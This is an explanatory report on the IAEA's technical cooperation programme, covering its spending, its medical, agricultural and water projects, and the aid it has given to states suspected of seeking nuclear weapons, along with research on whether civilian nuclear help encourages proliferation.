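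Several developing countries did build reactors, including India, Argentina and South Korea. They had larger grids than most, and their governments were willing to support a nuclear industry for decades. Elsewhere the two accidents made reactors, already a difficult investment, harder to justify. Regulators demanded new safety features, which lengthened construction and raised interest costs, and the public in many countries turned against nuclear power.

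### Where the money goes

By 2007 the change in technical cooperation was largely complete. In that year, according to the GAO, human health took 28.3% of spending and food and agriculture 12.8%, while nuclear power took 3.6%. The IAEA divides the €137.3 million that it spent on the programme in 2024 as follows:

| Field | € million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Health and nutrition | 41.6 | 30.3% |
| Food and agriculture | 28.2 | 20.5% |
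| Nuclear knowledge development and management | 22.6 | 16.5% |
| Safety and security | 20.6 | 15.0% |
| Water and the environment | 9.7 | 7.1% |
| Industrial applications and radiation technology | 7.4 | 5.4% |
| Energy | 7.3 | 5.3% |

The Agency has changed its categories since 2007, so the two sets of figures are only roughly comparable. Nuclear power's share in 2007 was 6.0% if it includes the 2.4% spent on energy planning and related training, which is close to the 5.3% in 2024. The share for food and agriculture seems to have grown most.

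Health and nutrition accounted for 46.6% of spending in Africa, while safety and security accounted for 27.0% in Europe, which has many ageing reactors. Energy projects in Africa cost €1.6 million, or about €33,000 for each of the 47 countries that received help there. That is enough for advice and training but not for even the early site studies for a power plant.

The Agency's leaders did not plan this shift. American officials told the GAO that spreading the money over 18 technical areas weakened the programme and that the Agency should choose four or five. Agency officials agreed in principle but said they had little freedom to set priorities because they had to respond to governments' requests. The size of the programme probably influenced those requests too, since a ministry that can expect a few hundred thousand euros a year will ask for something that costs that much.

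### Radiotherapy and Rays of Hope

The modern radiotherapy machine is a linear accelerator, which drives electrons to nearly the speed of light and fires them into a metal target to produce X-rays. Staff aim the beam at the tumour from several directions, so the doses overlap there and the surrounding tissue receives less. The X-rays damage the DNA of the cells they pass through. Healthy cells usually repair this damage better than cancer cells do, so doctors spread the treatment over many sessions.

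In 2022 the Agency launched Rays of Hope to bring radiotherapy and medical imaging to countries that lack them, starting in Africa. By February 2026 the initiative had delivered 10 linear accelerators and 55 mammography machines and raised more than €90 million from donors, according to Devdiscourse's *World Cancer Day*. It relies on established cancer hospitals, called Anchor Centres, to train staff from neighbouring countries. There were 12 of these centres in mid-2025, and the G-77 counted 18 a year later, 11 of them in its member countries.

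Malawi opened its first public radiotherapy centre in Lilongwe in July 2025. The IAEA advised on everything from the design of the bunker, the thick-walled room that contains the radiation, to the equipment specifications. Niger opened its first centre in 2021 after more than a decade of preparation with the IAEA, and began with a cobalt-60 machine. Cobalt-60 machines need less electricity and maintenance than accelerators, but they contain a strong radioactive source that the hospital must guard for years. Niger has since built a bunker for an accelerator.

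Grossi named Kenya, Malawi and Niger as recipients of linear accelerators in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*. In 2024 those three countries received €10.8 million of the €30.1 million that the Agency spent on national projects in Africa. The published table does not separate radiotherapy from other work, but the cost of the accelerators is the most likely reason the three countries' share was so large.

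The initiative is still small compared with the need. If one accelerator treats about 500 patients a year, ten can treat 5,000. The IAEA says cancer kills around 2,000 people a day in Africa, or about 730,000 a year. Radiotherapy could not have helped all of them, but it could have helped far more than 5,000.

An older and much cheaper service, which checks radiotherapy doses, gives better evidence of benefit. Too little radiation fails to control the tumour, and too much injures the patient. The Agency and the World Health Organization therefore post small radiation detectors to hospitals. Staff give a detector what they believe to be a set dose and return it to the Agency's laboratory near Vienna, which measures the dose it actually received. When Agency physicists analysed the results in 2000, about 65% of hospitals taking part for the first time were within 5% of the right dose, compared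 with more than 80% of those that had taken part before. Hospitals that return may be more careful to begin with, so the audit may not explain the whole difference. But a hospital outside the 5% limit learns that its patients are getting the wrong dose, which it might not have discovered otherwise.

### Sterile insects

The sterile insect technique uses radiation to control pests. Workers breed the insects by the million and expose them to a dose high enough to damage the chromosomes in the males' sperm but low enough that the males can still compete for mates. Aircraft then release the males, and wild females that mate with them produce no offspring.

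The American entomologist Edward Knipling, who devised the method, showed why it becomes more effective as it goes on. Suppose an area has a million wild males and as many females, and the population would normally grow fivefold in each generation. If workers release nine million sterile males each time, only one mating in ten is fertile at first:

Generation 1: 1,000,000 × 1/10 × 5 = 500,000

Generation 2: 500,000 × 1/19 × 5 ≈ 132,000

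Generation 3: 132,000 × 1/69 × 5 ≈ 9,500

Generation 4: 9,500 × 1/950 × 5 ≈ 50

Insecticide kills a similar fraction of the insects each time and often misses the last few. Sterile males seek out the remaining females, and the fewer wild males there are, the more sterile ones each female meets. Releasing sterile males is expensive against a large population, so projects usually reduce it with insecticide first.

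The Agency's best-known success was on Unguja, the main island of Zanzibar, where tsetse flies spread a disease that weakens and kills cattle. After farmers and project staff had reduced the flies with insecticide, aircraft dropped more than 8.5 million sterile males between August 1994 and December 1997. Traps caught the last wild flies in September 1996, and the releases continued for over a year without another catch. This is strong evidence that the sterile males worked, because trap catches measure the pest directly and insecticide alone had not eliminated it. But the sea keeps new flies from reaching Unguja, while on the mainland they can return from the next district unless the project covers the whole area they live in.

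The gains from even a very large project may not last. The United States and its neighbours used sterile males to clear North and Central America of the New World screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat the flesh of living animals. The fly has since spread back from Panama into Mexico. Grossi told the Board in June 2025 that the Agency had raised money to fight it through Atoms4Food, a joint initiative with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO).

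### Isotopes in water

Isotope hydrology uses the atoms in water to find out where it came from and how long it has been underground. A small fraction of water molecules contain a heavier form of oxygen, oxygen-18. Heavy molecules evaporate less easily and fall as rain sooner, so rain high in the mountains contains fewer of them than rain near the coast. Hydrologists express the difference from ocean water in parts per thousand. Suppose local rain measures −4, a river fed by distant mountains −9 and water from a village well −6:

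share of river water in the well = (−6 + 4) ÷ (−9 + 4) = 40%

If the river is polluted or a dam upstream reduces its flow, the village now knows that its well is at risk.

Radioactive isotopes show the water's age. Tritium, which decays by half every 12 years, mostly indicates water that fell after the hydrogen bomb tests of the 1950s. Carbon-14 dates water that is thousands of years old, and krypton-81 can reach back about a million. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Agency's Activities related to Nuclear Science, Technology and Applications* (2025), the Agency is also developing a way to measure radio-sulphur, which would identify water less than a year old.

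In 2004 scientists reported krypton-81 measurements showing that water from six wells in Egypt's Western Desert was between about 200,000 and one million years old. The wells draw on the Nubian aquifer, which Egypt shares with Chad, Libya and Sudan. The water's age meant that rain is refilling the aquifer far too slowly to make up for what these countries pump out. American researchers led that study, but the Agency later helped the four governments study the aquifer together, and they agreed on a joint management plan in 2013. Isotope measurements can show that governments are using up a reserve, but not how they should share it or whether they will pump less.

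Many current projects are more modest. In March 2026 Australia hosted a course on sampling and interpreting isotopes for Pacific island states, where seawater can spoil coastal wells, according to the Australian Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna. The Agency has also agreed to help Niger build a national water quality laboratory with World Bank money.

### Counting deliveries and measuring benefits

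All three techniques work when people use them well. It is harder to tell whether the programme as a whole does much good, because the Agency mostly counts what it provides rather than the results. For 2024 it reported 1,783 fellowships and scientific visits, 180 regional and interregional training courses and an implementation rate of 86%. The implementation rate is the share of the year's available budget that the Agency spent or committed, so it would rise even if the money bought equipment that nobody used.

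The figures for the newer initiatives are similar. By June 2025, 23 countries had joined Atoms4Food, which had sent laboratory equipment to 16 countries in Asia and the Pacific. ZODIAC, which helps laboratories detect diseases that pass from animals to people, had equipped and trained more than 50 of the 129 laboratories that governments had nominated. Under NUTEC Plastics, 104 countries were monitoring plastic particles in the sea. These figures measure activity, but not how many outbreaks the laboratories caught early or how much more food farmers grew.

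The programme has long struggled to show whether its projects work. It adopted 12 performance indicators in 2002. The GAO found that, for 2006, the Agency reported meeting six, missing one and being unable to measure another, and gave no assessment of the other four. Meeting all 12 would have revealed little, because the indicators covered matters such as how many members paid their full share into the Technical Cooperation Fund. The Agency's internal auditor concluded in 2007 that the programme had no robust, consistent way to assess whether projects worked. Agency officials accepted that the indicators were out of date, and said that governments often could not supply reliable figures on the problem a project was meant to solve.

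A harsher independent evaluation of the FAO in the same year found that its long partnership with the Agency on nuclear techniques in farming no longer gave a high return, and recommended that the FAO stop funding it. The partnership survived and now runs Atoms4Food.

Some benefits never appear in such assessments. Nutritionists can measure how much energy people burn by having them drink water containing heavy isotopes and tracking how quickly the isotopes leave the body. Researchers used the Agency's database of these measurements to develop an equation for checking what people say they eat, and concluded that over a quarter of the data in two widely used nutrition databases was inaccurate. This work will improve research in countries that never had a project.

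The Agency has begun to test what trainees have learned and to survey them afterwards. In June 2026 the EU (2026) noted the Agency's efforts to develop verifiable indicators of results and of whether they last. This evidence would be more persuasive if it also showed whether the same money would have helped more people if spent differently. Many poor countries could spend it on vaccines or surgery instead of radiotherapy, but the Agency can offer only nuclear techniques.

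### What a weapons programme could use

Health, food and water accounted for 58% of technical cooperation spending in 2024, and very little of that would help anyone build a bomb. A hospital's linear accelerator contains no bomb material, and people who learn to breed sterile flies do not learn how to make any. The Agency can therefore provide most of what governments now ask for without spreading the ability to make nuclear weapons.

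The Agency's programme mostly avoided the danger that Molotov had raised in 1954 because reactors cost too much, not because of a policy to make assistance safer. Nuclear knowledge, industrial applications and energy, the remaining fields, took 27% of the money. They deserve more attention than that share suggests, because some of the money trains people in reactor physics or in handling highly radioactive material. One project can matter more than a hundred hospital machines, as Iran's request for help with its reactor at Arak showed.

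### The return of nuclear power

The Agency never stopped advising on reactors, and under Grossi it is again promoting them vigorously. At the UN climate conference in Dubai in December 2023, more than 20 governments pledged to work towards tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. In June 2025 Grossi put the world total at 416 operating reactors with 376 gigawatts of capacity, which supplied just under 10% of the world's electricity. Tripling that capacity would mean adding about 750 gigawatts in 25 years, or 30 a year, in addition to replacing any reactors that close. The world has built at about that rate only in the mid-1980s. The Agency's latest estimates indicate that capacity could more than triple by 2060 (Global Issues, *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification*, 2026).

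Agency teams have reviewed the plans of Ghana, Kenya, Uganda and several other African countries that want a first nuclear plant, checking whether they have the laws, regulators and staff to run one. In 2025 the Agency started an "SMR School" to teach officials about small modular reactors. SMRs usually have an output of up to 300 megawatts, and manufacturers would build most of each one in a factory. The G-77 considers them especially valuable for countries with limited grids, provided they are cost-effective.

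That condition is hard to meet. SMRs solve the grid problem of the 1960s but bring back the cost problem, which their supporters expect to offset by building many identical units. If each doubling of the number built cuts the cost by 10%, then by the 0.6 rule a 300-megawatt design would need about 24 units to match the cost per kilowatt of a 1,000-megawatt plant. A 100-megawatt design, which would suit smaller grids, would need about 400. Simpler designs may cost less than the rule predicts, and in a remote place the alternative may be expensive diesel rather than a large reactor. In 2023, however, a group of towns in the western United States cancelled the country's leading SMR project after the expected price of its electricity rose from $58 to $89 a megawatt-hour.

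Nuclear plants may now be easier to finance. In June 2025 the World Bank ended its long-standing refusal to fund nuclear power and signed a partnership with the Agency to build up the Bank's nuclear expertise, help extend the lives of existing plants and speed up the development of SMRs. The Bank had previously made only one loan for a nuclear plant, to Italy in 1959. A Bank loan could lower a country's interest costs and bring in other lenders, although the borrower would still carry the debt if construction ran late, as it did at Bataan.

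Most of the Agency's own work on nuclear power is outside the technical cooperation programme. For 2026 the IAEA assigns its nuclear power programme €11.0 million from the regular budget, which members must fund, and €6.9 million from technical cooperation. It lists another €6.8 million of work that needs donors. Human health receives €10.0 million from the regular budget and €35.2 million from technical cooperation. Members that reject nuclear power, such as Austria, therefore help to pay for its promotion, while cancer treatment depends mostly on voluntary payments. Only part of the €11.0 million is for promotion, since it also supports the operation of existing plants. About €3.1 million of it helps countries prepare for nuclear power.

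These are small sums for work that could greatly increase the Agency's other responsibilities, especially inspections. The Agency already applies safeguards to a record amount of material and expects pledges to triple nuclear capacity to add much more, but its regular budget is not growing. Some critics also doubt that an organisation that campaigns for reactors can police them impartially.

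## Nuclear assistance to states suspected of seeking weapons

Very little of the Agency's technical cooperation could help anyone build a bomb, but some of it has gone to governments that other countries suspected of trying to build one. Iran, Syria and North Korea are the main cases. India, Pakistan and Israel also receive help, although they never joined the NPT and have nuclear weapons. Israel does not acknowledge having them.

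### Iran and the Bushehr power station

A German company began building two reactors near Bushehr, Iran, in the 1970s and stopped after the 1979 revolution. In 1995 Russia agreed to finish the first one for $800 million. The American government opposed the sale because it believed that any nuclear technology or training could help Iran develop a weapon. A former CIA director told a Senate subcommittee in April 1997 that running the reactor would give Iranians expertise relevant to making bombs.

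The US General Accounting Office's *Nuclear Nonproliferation and Safety* (1997) describes how the Agency was meanwhile helping Iran to prepare for the plant. The Agency had budgeted about $1.3 million for 1995 to 1999 for three projects, which were to train Iranian regulators to assess safety, set up a centre for emergencies and accident analysis, and prepare a nuclear technology centre to support the plant. By May 1997 it had spent about $250,000 of this. Three earlier projects, which cost about $906,000, helped Iran to evaluate bids, assess the half-built plant and install a radioactive waste incinerator. Two more, completed in 1985, cost $107,000.

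The Agency budgeted about $2.3 million for its help, or 0.3% of the price of the Russian contract, and may not have spent it all. Much of the help concerned safety, which Iran's neighbours also had reason to want. Iran's enrichment programme was the likelier route to a bomb. It grew from centrifuge designs that Iran secretly bought through the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

The journalist Mark Hibbs reported in 2003 that the Agency's officials had planned in 1983 to help Iran learn to make uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich, and had dropped the idea after American officials objected.

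The Agency also did not know about all of Iran's nuclear work when it assisted the country. In the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Secretariat assessed that three undeclared locations were part of a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The Bushehr projects of the 1990s therefore ran alongside secret work that inspectors had not found. Nobody has shown that the projects contributed to that work, but the Agency could not have ruled this out when it approved them, because a government can move trained engineers from one programme to another.

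In 2007 the State Department raised another problem, telling Congress that three of the Agency's Bushehr projects involved technology that might have been subject to export controls if Iran had tried to buy it directly. It said the United States and other "responsible members" of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the governments that coordinate rules for nuclear exports, would have refused to sell it. Russia, also a member of the group, was building the entire plant, so suppliers were hardly united in refusing to help Bushehr. Still, technical cooperation gave Iran some of what several of the programme's main donors would not have supplied themselves.

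### What the Security Council allowed

In September 2005 the Board found that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations, but the Agency did not restrict its projects there until early 2007. The Secretariat could not cut off help by itself. The Board could have done so under Article XII of the Statute, but it waited for the Security Council.

On 23 December 2006 the Council adopted resolution 1737, which imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme. It limited the Agency's technical cooperation there to food, farming, medicine, safety and other humanitarian purposes, except for work needed on light-water reactors such as Bushehr. It prohibited any help related to enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water.

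The Secretariat then reviewed all 55 projects in which Iran took part or was entitled to take part. According to IAEA's *Cooperation between the Islamic Republic of Iran and the Agency* (2007), 33 projects could continue, 10 had to stop, and Iran could take part in the other 12 only if the Secretariat approved each activity separately. The Board accepted this on 8 March 2007. The widely reported figure of 22 suspended projects, as in UN News' *In nuclear dispute with Iran UN atomic watchdog suspends 22 technical aid* (2007), combines the 10 and the 12.

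Before the vote, an Iranian official, Mohammad Saeedi, said it would affect about 10% of Iran's cooperation with the Agency, according to IRNA's *Saeedi On Upcoming IAEA Board of Governors Meeting, Bushehr Construction Progress* (2007). The 22 projects were 40% of the list. But the 40% figure overstates Iran's loss, because several of the ten projects that stopped were regional courses on planning and managing projects. Only three of Iran's 15 national projects stopped.

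The resolution sorted projects by purpose rather than by risk, with some odd results. Iran lost a project on using radiation to make cable insulation and heat-shrinkable materials. It kept one that prepared the owners of the Bushehr reactor to start it up and run it, which the Secretariat classed as safety, and a study of whether to upgrade the Tehran Research Reactor. The Secretariat's reading was defensible, since nobody gains from an unsafe reactor, but an official who wanted to preserve a project had a strong incentive to describe it as safety work.

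The EU defended the cuts by citing both the resolution and Article II of the Statute, which requires the Agency to ensure that its help does not further any military purpose. By that argument, the Board could have acted in 2005 without waiting for the UN Security Council. The Council continued to exempt development aid when, in March 2007, it called on governments and international lenders to make no new grants or cheap loans to the Iranian government except for humanitarian and developmental purposes.

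### After the sanctions returned

The Council lifted these limits in January 2016 as a result of the nuclear deal that Iran had reached with six powers in 2015, so no UN restriction applied to the €460,805 that the Agency spent on national projects in Iran in 2024. Three quarters of that money paid for human resources, such as experts and training, rather than equipment. With Iran's estimated share of regional projects, the total was €647,269, according to the IAEA. Iran paid nothing into the Technical Cooperation Fund (TCF) that year, but it paid the €28,094 it owed in participation costs. In November 2024 the Board asked the Secretariat for the comprehensive assessment that described the three undeclared sites.

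Britain, France and Germany used a clause in the deal to bring back the UN sanctions, along with resolution 1737, on 28 September 2025. Iran, Russia and China do not accept that this was lawful, but the Board has acted as though it was. On 20 November 2025 it asked Grossi to report on Iran's implementation of the Council's resolutions, and he did so in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2026/8)* (2026).

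If the Secretariat reads resolution 1737 as it did in 2007, Iran can still get help with cancer treatment, farming, water and the safety of the Bushehr reactor, but not with industrial uses of radiation or planning a wider nuclear power programme. Little of the present assistance may have to stop, because governments now mostly ask for the kinds of help the resolution allows. The sanctions affect what Iran could request next more than the help it already receives.

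### What inspectors can still see in Iran

The Agency has lost track of most of the important nuclear material in Iran. In November 2025 Grossi told the Board that inspectors had returned to many of the sites not hit in the June bombing. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and all inspections stopped. Since then inspectors have entered only Bushehr, around the beginning of June and again from 12 to 15 September.

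Journalists have seen the Agency's latest confidential report to member states, dated 13 November 2026. According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026), the Agency still cannot verify the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which Grossi has said could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Agency guidelines call for checking such material every month, but inspectors have not seen it for about 17 months. The IAEA (2026) said in June that they have lost "continuity of knowledge". No unbroken record of seals and cameras connects the old inventory to the present one, so even if inspectors return, they will have to establish afresh what exists and where.

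The Agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that the bombers targeted.

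At the Board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy (2026), *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming his country for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran says talks on inspections cannot proceed while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites. It has also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and has stressed that the Agency must keep what it learns confidential.

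Iran's fear that a disclosed site could become a target is reasonable after two rounds of bombing. This fear explains its refusal to reveal the Isfahan plant better than it explains its other restrictions on inspectors. Between the two attacks, Iran let inspectors visit undamaged sites but kept them out of the damaged ones, where much of the highly enriched uranium had been. The Agency has proposed "technical and gradual measures" for the inspectors' return, and Iran says it will resume its obligations once conditions permit.

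The Agency's inspectors can now check only one plant in Iran, Bushehr, which is the plant the American government had least wanted the Agency to assist. They cannot see the plants that Iran built without the Agency's help. Bushehr burns uranium from Russia enriched to 4.5%.

### Syria's power-plant study

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the desert near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria. In April 2008 the American government published intelligence that the building had been a nearly finished reactor, built secretly with North Korean help and suited to making plutonium. The Agency sent inspectors in June, but Syria then refused them further visits.

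Syria had meanwhile asked for technical cooperation on a feasibility study for a nuclear power plant, and the Board considered the request that November. Several governments, including the United States, called approval "wholly inappropriate" while Syria was not fully cooperating with the investigation. ElBaradei, the Director General, answered that blocking the project before the Agency had verified the claims would be inappropriate. The Board approved the study after the Secretariat promised to watch it closely, report as appropriate and ensure that Syria used any equipment only for the stated purpose.

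ElBaradei was applying a presumption of innocence, which is more appropriate in a court than in a programme of voluntary help. Delaying the study would have done Syria little harm, since it was many years from building a power plant, and Syria could have shortened any delay by admitting the inspectors. In 2011 the Agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. The Board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

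Approving the study probably did not bring Syria closer to a bomb either. Such studies deal with electricity demand, sites and costs, and the destroyed building had already shown that Syria could obtain a reactor by other means. But the approval damaged the Agency's authority, because it showed a government under investigation that it could obstruct inspectors and still receive nuclear assistance.

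After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government took a different approach. By October 2025 Grossi was describing renewed inspection efforts in Syria, according to UN News' *UN nuclear watchdog highlights Iran, Syria and Ukraine as key global* (2025). On 16 September 2026 Syria and the Agency signed a country programme framework for 2026 to 2031. *Syria, IAEA sign Country Programme Framework* (Alalouni, 2026) lists seven priorities, including health, food, water, energy planning and nuclear knowledge management. Assistance and inspections in Syria are expanding together, roughly as intended under the NPT.

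### Prospecting for uranium in North Korea

From 1987 to 1994 the Agency spent about $396,000 on two projects to help North Korea find uranium. It supplied a considerable amount of exploration equipment, a computer and software. North Korea had joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992. Inspectors soon found that its account of its plutonium did not match their measurements.

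In early 1994 the Director General, Hans Blix, assured members of the US Congress that the Agency had suspended assistance to North Korea. The American ambassador in Vienna then learned that several projects were still running or had recently begun. At the Board's June meeting, the United States asked Blix to suspend all work related to nuclear material, the fuel cycle and industrial uses until North Korea complied. The Board suspended all but medical assistance. North Korea left the Agency within days, and its remaining projects ended. The Agency's accounts still show a debt of $39,712.

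Uranium prospecting is not among the four "sensitive technological areas" in the Agency's rules. But ore was useful to North Korea in a way that it would not be to most countries, because its reactor at Yongbyon ran on natural uranium and made plutonium. A domestic supply freed it from foreign sellers who might demand inspections. The reactor started in 1986, before the Agency's projects, so they did not make the programme possible, though they may have made it a little easier to sustain. The sum was small only in comparison with the cost of a power plant. The Agency has also paid for uranium exploration in Iran.

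### Help outside the treaty

India, Pakistan and Israel have been IAEA members since before the NPT took effect. The table shows the assistance they received alongside that received by the four states the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism when the GAO totaled the earlier figures. The 2024 figures are from the IAEA, and the totals for that year include an estimated share of regional projects.

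| State | Assistance 1997–2007, $ million | National projects 2024, € thousand | Total with regional share 2024, € thousand | Paid to the TCF 2024, € thousand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 15.6 | 461 | 647 | 0 |
| Syria | 14.5 | 176 | 607 | 9 |
| Cuba | 13.7 | 884 | 1,406 | 43 |
| Sudan | 11.9 | 49 | 311 | 0 |
| Pakistan | 17.3 | 1,272 | 1,675 | 106 |
| Israel | 3.9 | 198 | 308 | 389 |
| India | 3.4 | 0 | 68 | 964 |

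Pakistan received more than any of the four listed states from 1997 to 2007, and in 2024 its national programme was the second largest in Asia, after Jordan's. India has taken little. It requested no national projects between 1979 and 1997 and still receives help only through regional projects. In 2024 it paid about 14 times as much into the TCF as it received, and Israel also paid in more than it received. The projects in Israel and Pakistan have covered topics such as fruit flies, nuclear medicine and reactor safety.

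These three cases raise a different objection from the others. The countries already have nuclear weapons, so assistance cannot lead them to a first bomb, and most of the fields it covers are harmless. But the states that joined the NPT gave up nuclear weapons partly in return for help with peaceful uses, and Pakistan gets more of that help than most of them without having given up anything.

### What the American auditors could find out

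Many of the figures on these cases come from three reviews by the GAO, which often had poor access to information. The first, published in September 1997, found that about $52 million of the roughly $800 million that the Agency had spent on technical cooperation since 1958 went to seven countries of concern, including Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. Most American officials did not think the programme as a whole was dangerous. But nobody in Washington reviewed all its projects, and neither did the Agency's own safeguards staff. The Board had therefore approved the Bushehr projects before there was any routine screening for weapons risks.

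The auditors also examined two projects at an unfinished nuclear power plant in Cuba. The United States objected to these mainly over safety and wasted money, since Cuba was unlikely to find the funds to finish the plant.

The 1997 review led the American government to begin checking proposals systematically. In the second audit, in 2009, auditors examined whether Washington and the Agency restricted help for states of concern, how well they checked projects for weapons risks, and how well the Agency managed the programme. From December 2007 to March 2009 the auditors interviewed officials in Washington, Vienna and the American nuclear laboratories and analysed the Agency's financial records. They judged the records reliable enough, so the figure of $55.7 million for 111 projects in Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria is sound.

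The auditors' findings about risk are much weaker, because neither they nor the American laboratories had seen much of the proposals or the Agency's screening. The auditors also dropped their review of a sample of safety projects because the Agency did not let them interview the staff responsible. The main reason for this secrecy is the Agency's policy that project information belongs to the government receiving the help and will not be released without its consent. Governments have legitimate reasons for wanting this, such as protecting reactor plans from commercial rivals. But other members must trust the Agency's screening without being able to check it.

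In March 2011 the GAO updated its findings for Congress in *More Progress Needed in Implementing Recommendations for IAEA's Technical Cooperation Program*, whose title gives the main conclusion. The update drew on documents and interviews with State and Energy Department officials, and repeated that the vast majority of projects had not transferred sensitive material or technology. Like the earlier reviews, it relied mainly on what American officials could learn from outside the Agency, so it could not establish whether the Agency's own screening worked.

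### Small sums, harmless fields and equal treatment

The programme's defenders first point out that the sums are small. Spread over 11 years and four countries, $55.7 million comes to about $1.3 million a country each year, which is too little to have financed anyone's bomb. The North Korean exploration projects cost less than a single radiotherapy machine. But the small sums do not show that the help was safe, because advice and training can be worth far more to a weapons programme than they cost.

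Defenders also say the projects' fields are harmless, and the evidence mostly supports them. The auditors looked at recent projects in Burma, Belarus and Venezuela, which were at odds with Washington, and saw no help with direct weapons applications. Eleven of Iran's 15 national projects passed the Security Council's test in 2007. However, a project's stated field can mislead. Iran said its heavy-water reactor at Arak was for making medical isotopes.

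American officials had another reason not to withhold the money. Arms Control Today's *GAO Details Nuclear Aid to Terrorism Sponsors* quotes the State Department's warning that doing so would "anger states in the developing world", whose votes it needed on other matters at the Agency. Senator Daniel Akaka, who had requested the audit, said he was troubled by its findings. The auditors replied that refusing to help pay for projects in states under American sanctions was a matter of principle. They also gave Congress the milder option of requiring the State Department to explain why it did not withhold the money. Between 1981 and 1995 the department had withheld more than $4 million over projects in Cuba, Iran and Libya, but its officials considered this a symbolic gesture that did not reduce the help those countries received.

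The Board can stop help to a state that has broken its safeguards commitments, so the legal argument that the Statute does not allow the Agency to discriminate is only partly right. The Board also excludes any state with an open safeguards issue from the Agency's fuel bank. That rule would have barred Syria from obtaining reactor fuel from the Agency in 2008, when it could obtain a study of where to build a reactor.

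Enriched uranium is more dangerous than a study, so stricter rules for the fuel bank make sense. But the Board could also suspend help with nuclear power and the fuel cycle whenever a state refuses to answer inspectors' questions, while continuing medical, farming and water projects. It did something close to this with North Korea in 1994 and, under the Security Council's resolution, with Iran in 2007. A standing rule would spare the Board a political fight over each country, and patients and farmers would lose nothing. Developing states would probably still object to attaching conditions to aid. One strong argument on their side is that the Board decides by majority which safeguards questions remain open, and the governments with the most influence there seldom need the help.

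## Does civilian nuclear help make weapons programmes more likely?

The cases of Iran, Syria and North Korea cannot show whether the Agency's help brought them closer to a bomb, because nobody knows what those governments would have done without it. Political scientists have tried to answer the question by comparing many countries over several decades. They disagree, partly because so few countries have started a weapons programme that reclassifying one can change the result.

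### How help could lead to a bomb

Peaceful help could lead to a weapons programme even if the government was honest about its intentions when it asked for help. Suppose a government will start a programme only if a bomb is worth more to it than the money, time and effort required. The bomb is worth 8 and the money, time and effort add up to 10, so it does nothing. Foreign partners then train its engineers, supply a research reactor and help it set up an atomic energy commission, which reduces the total to 7. The government now has a reason to start a programme.

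Civilian nuclear help makes no difference to a government that wouldn't build a bomb even with help, or to one that would build a bomb without it. It matters only to governments in between, and a new threat can move a government into that range. For example, a hostile neighbour could make a government want a bomb enough to start a programme if it has had help, but not otherwise. A researcher who measures the average effect across all countries could therefore miss a strong effect on a few.

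*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) describes two other ways that earlier writers had proposed a civilian programme could lead to weapons. A nuclear agency may lobby for weapons to increase its own budget or prestige. A civilian programme can also provide cover, because a country with power reactors can say it needs an enrichment or reprocessing plant to supply them, and cite Article IV of the NPT.

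### Fifteen cases

Miller tested the link between power reactors and weapons programmes with a data set in which each entry is one country in one year. His percentages imply that governments started weapons programmes in only 15 of the 6,198 entries from 1954 to 2000.

With so few cases, a researcher who tries enough explanations will find some that fit by chance. Miller notes that scholars have identified more than thirty supposedly significant predictors of nuclear proliferation, twice the number of programmes they are trying to predict.

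Cause and effect can also run the other way, since a government that wants a bomb has good reason to ask for reactors and training. Sweden set up its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a weapons programme. Researchers usually compare conditions in one year with weapons decisions in the next, but that does little to separate cause from effect when a government plans ten years ahead. Suppliers also favour friendly countries, some of which have dangerous enemies and would want a bomb even without the help.

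Even deciding whether a country started a weapons programme takes judgement. Miller counts Argentina among the countries that sought weapons, although scholars still debate whether it ever meant to build any.

### Agreements and sensitive technology

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) makes the broadest case against civilian help. Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to finish a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This fits the idea that help is decisive for governments already under pressure. He also found the effect for help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists, and concluded that no kind of assistance is "proliferation-proof".

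Fuhrmann's 2012 book, *Atomic Assistance*, separated the agreements by type and found that those concerning nuclear power were also associated with more weapons programmes. Miller points out that more than twenty countries, including Ireland, Luxembourg and New Zealand, signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. An agreement may therefore reflect a government's interests and friendships more than what it received. Fuhrmann's finding about security threats raises a similar difficulty, because threatened governments are the most likely to seek nuclear cooperation with weapons already in mind.

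Matthew Kroenig blames a much narrower kind of help. His 2010 book, *Exporting the Bomb*, argues that countries are more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they receive "sensitive" assistance, meaning enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs. This is easier to believe than the same claim about general training, because enrichment and reprocessing produce the explosive material itself. From the late 1950s, for example, France secretly helped Israel build a reactor and a reprocessing plant. But Israel's government already wanted the option of a bomb, and few governments have ever given such help to anyone. Kroenig's evidence better supports the claim that sensitive help speeds up governments already determined to get a bomb than the claim that it makes them want one.

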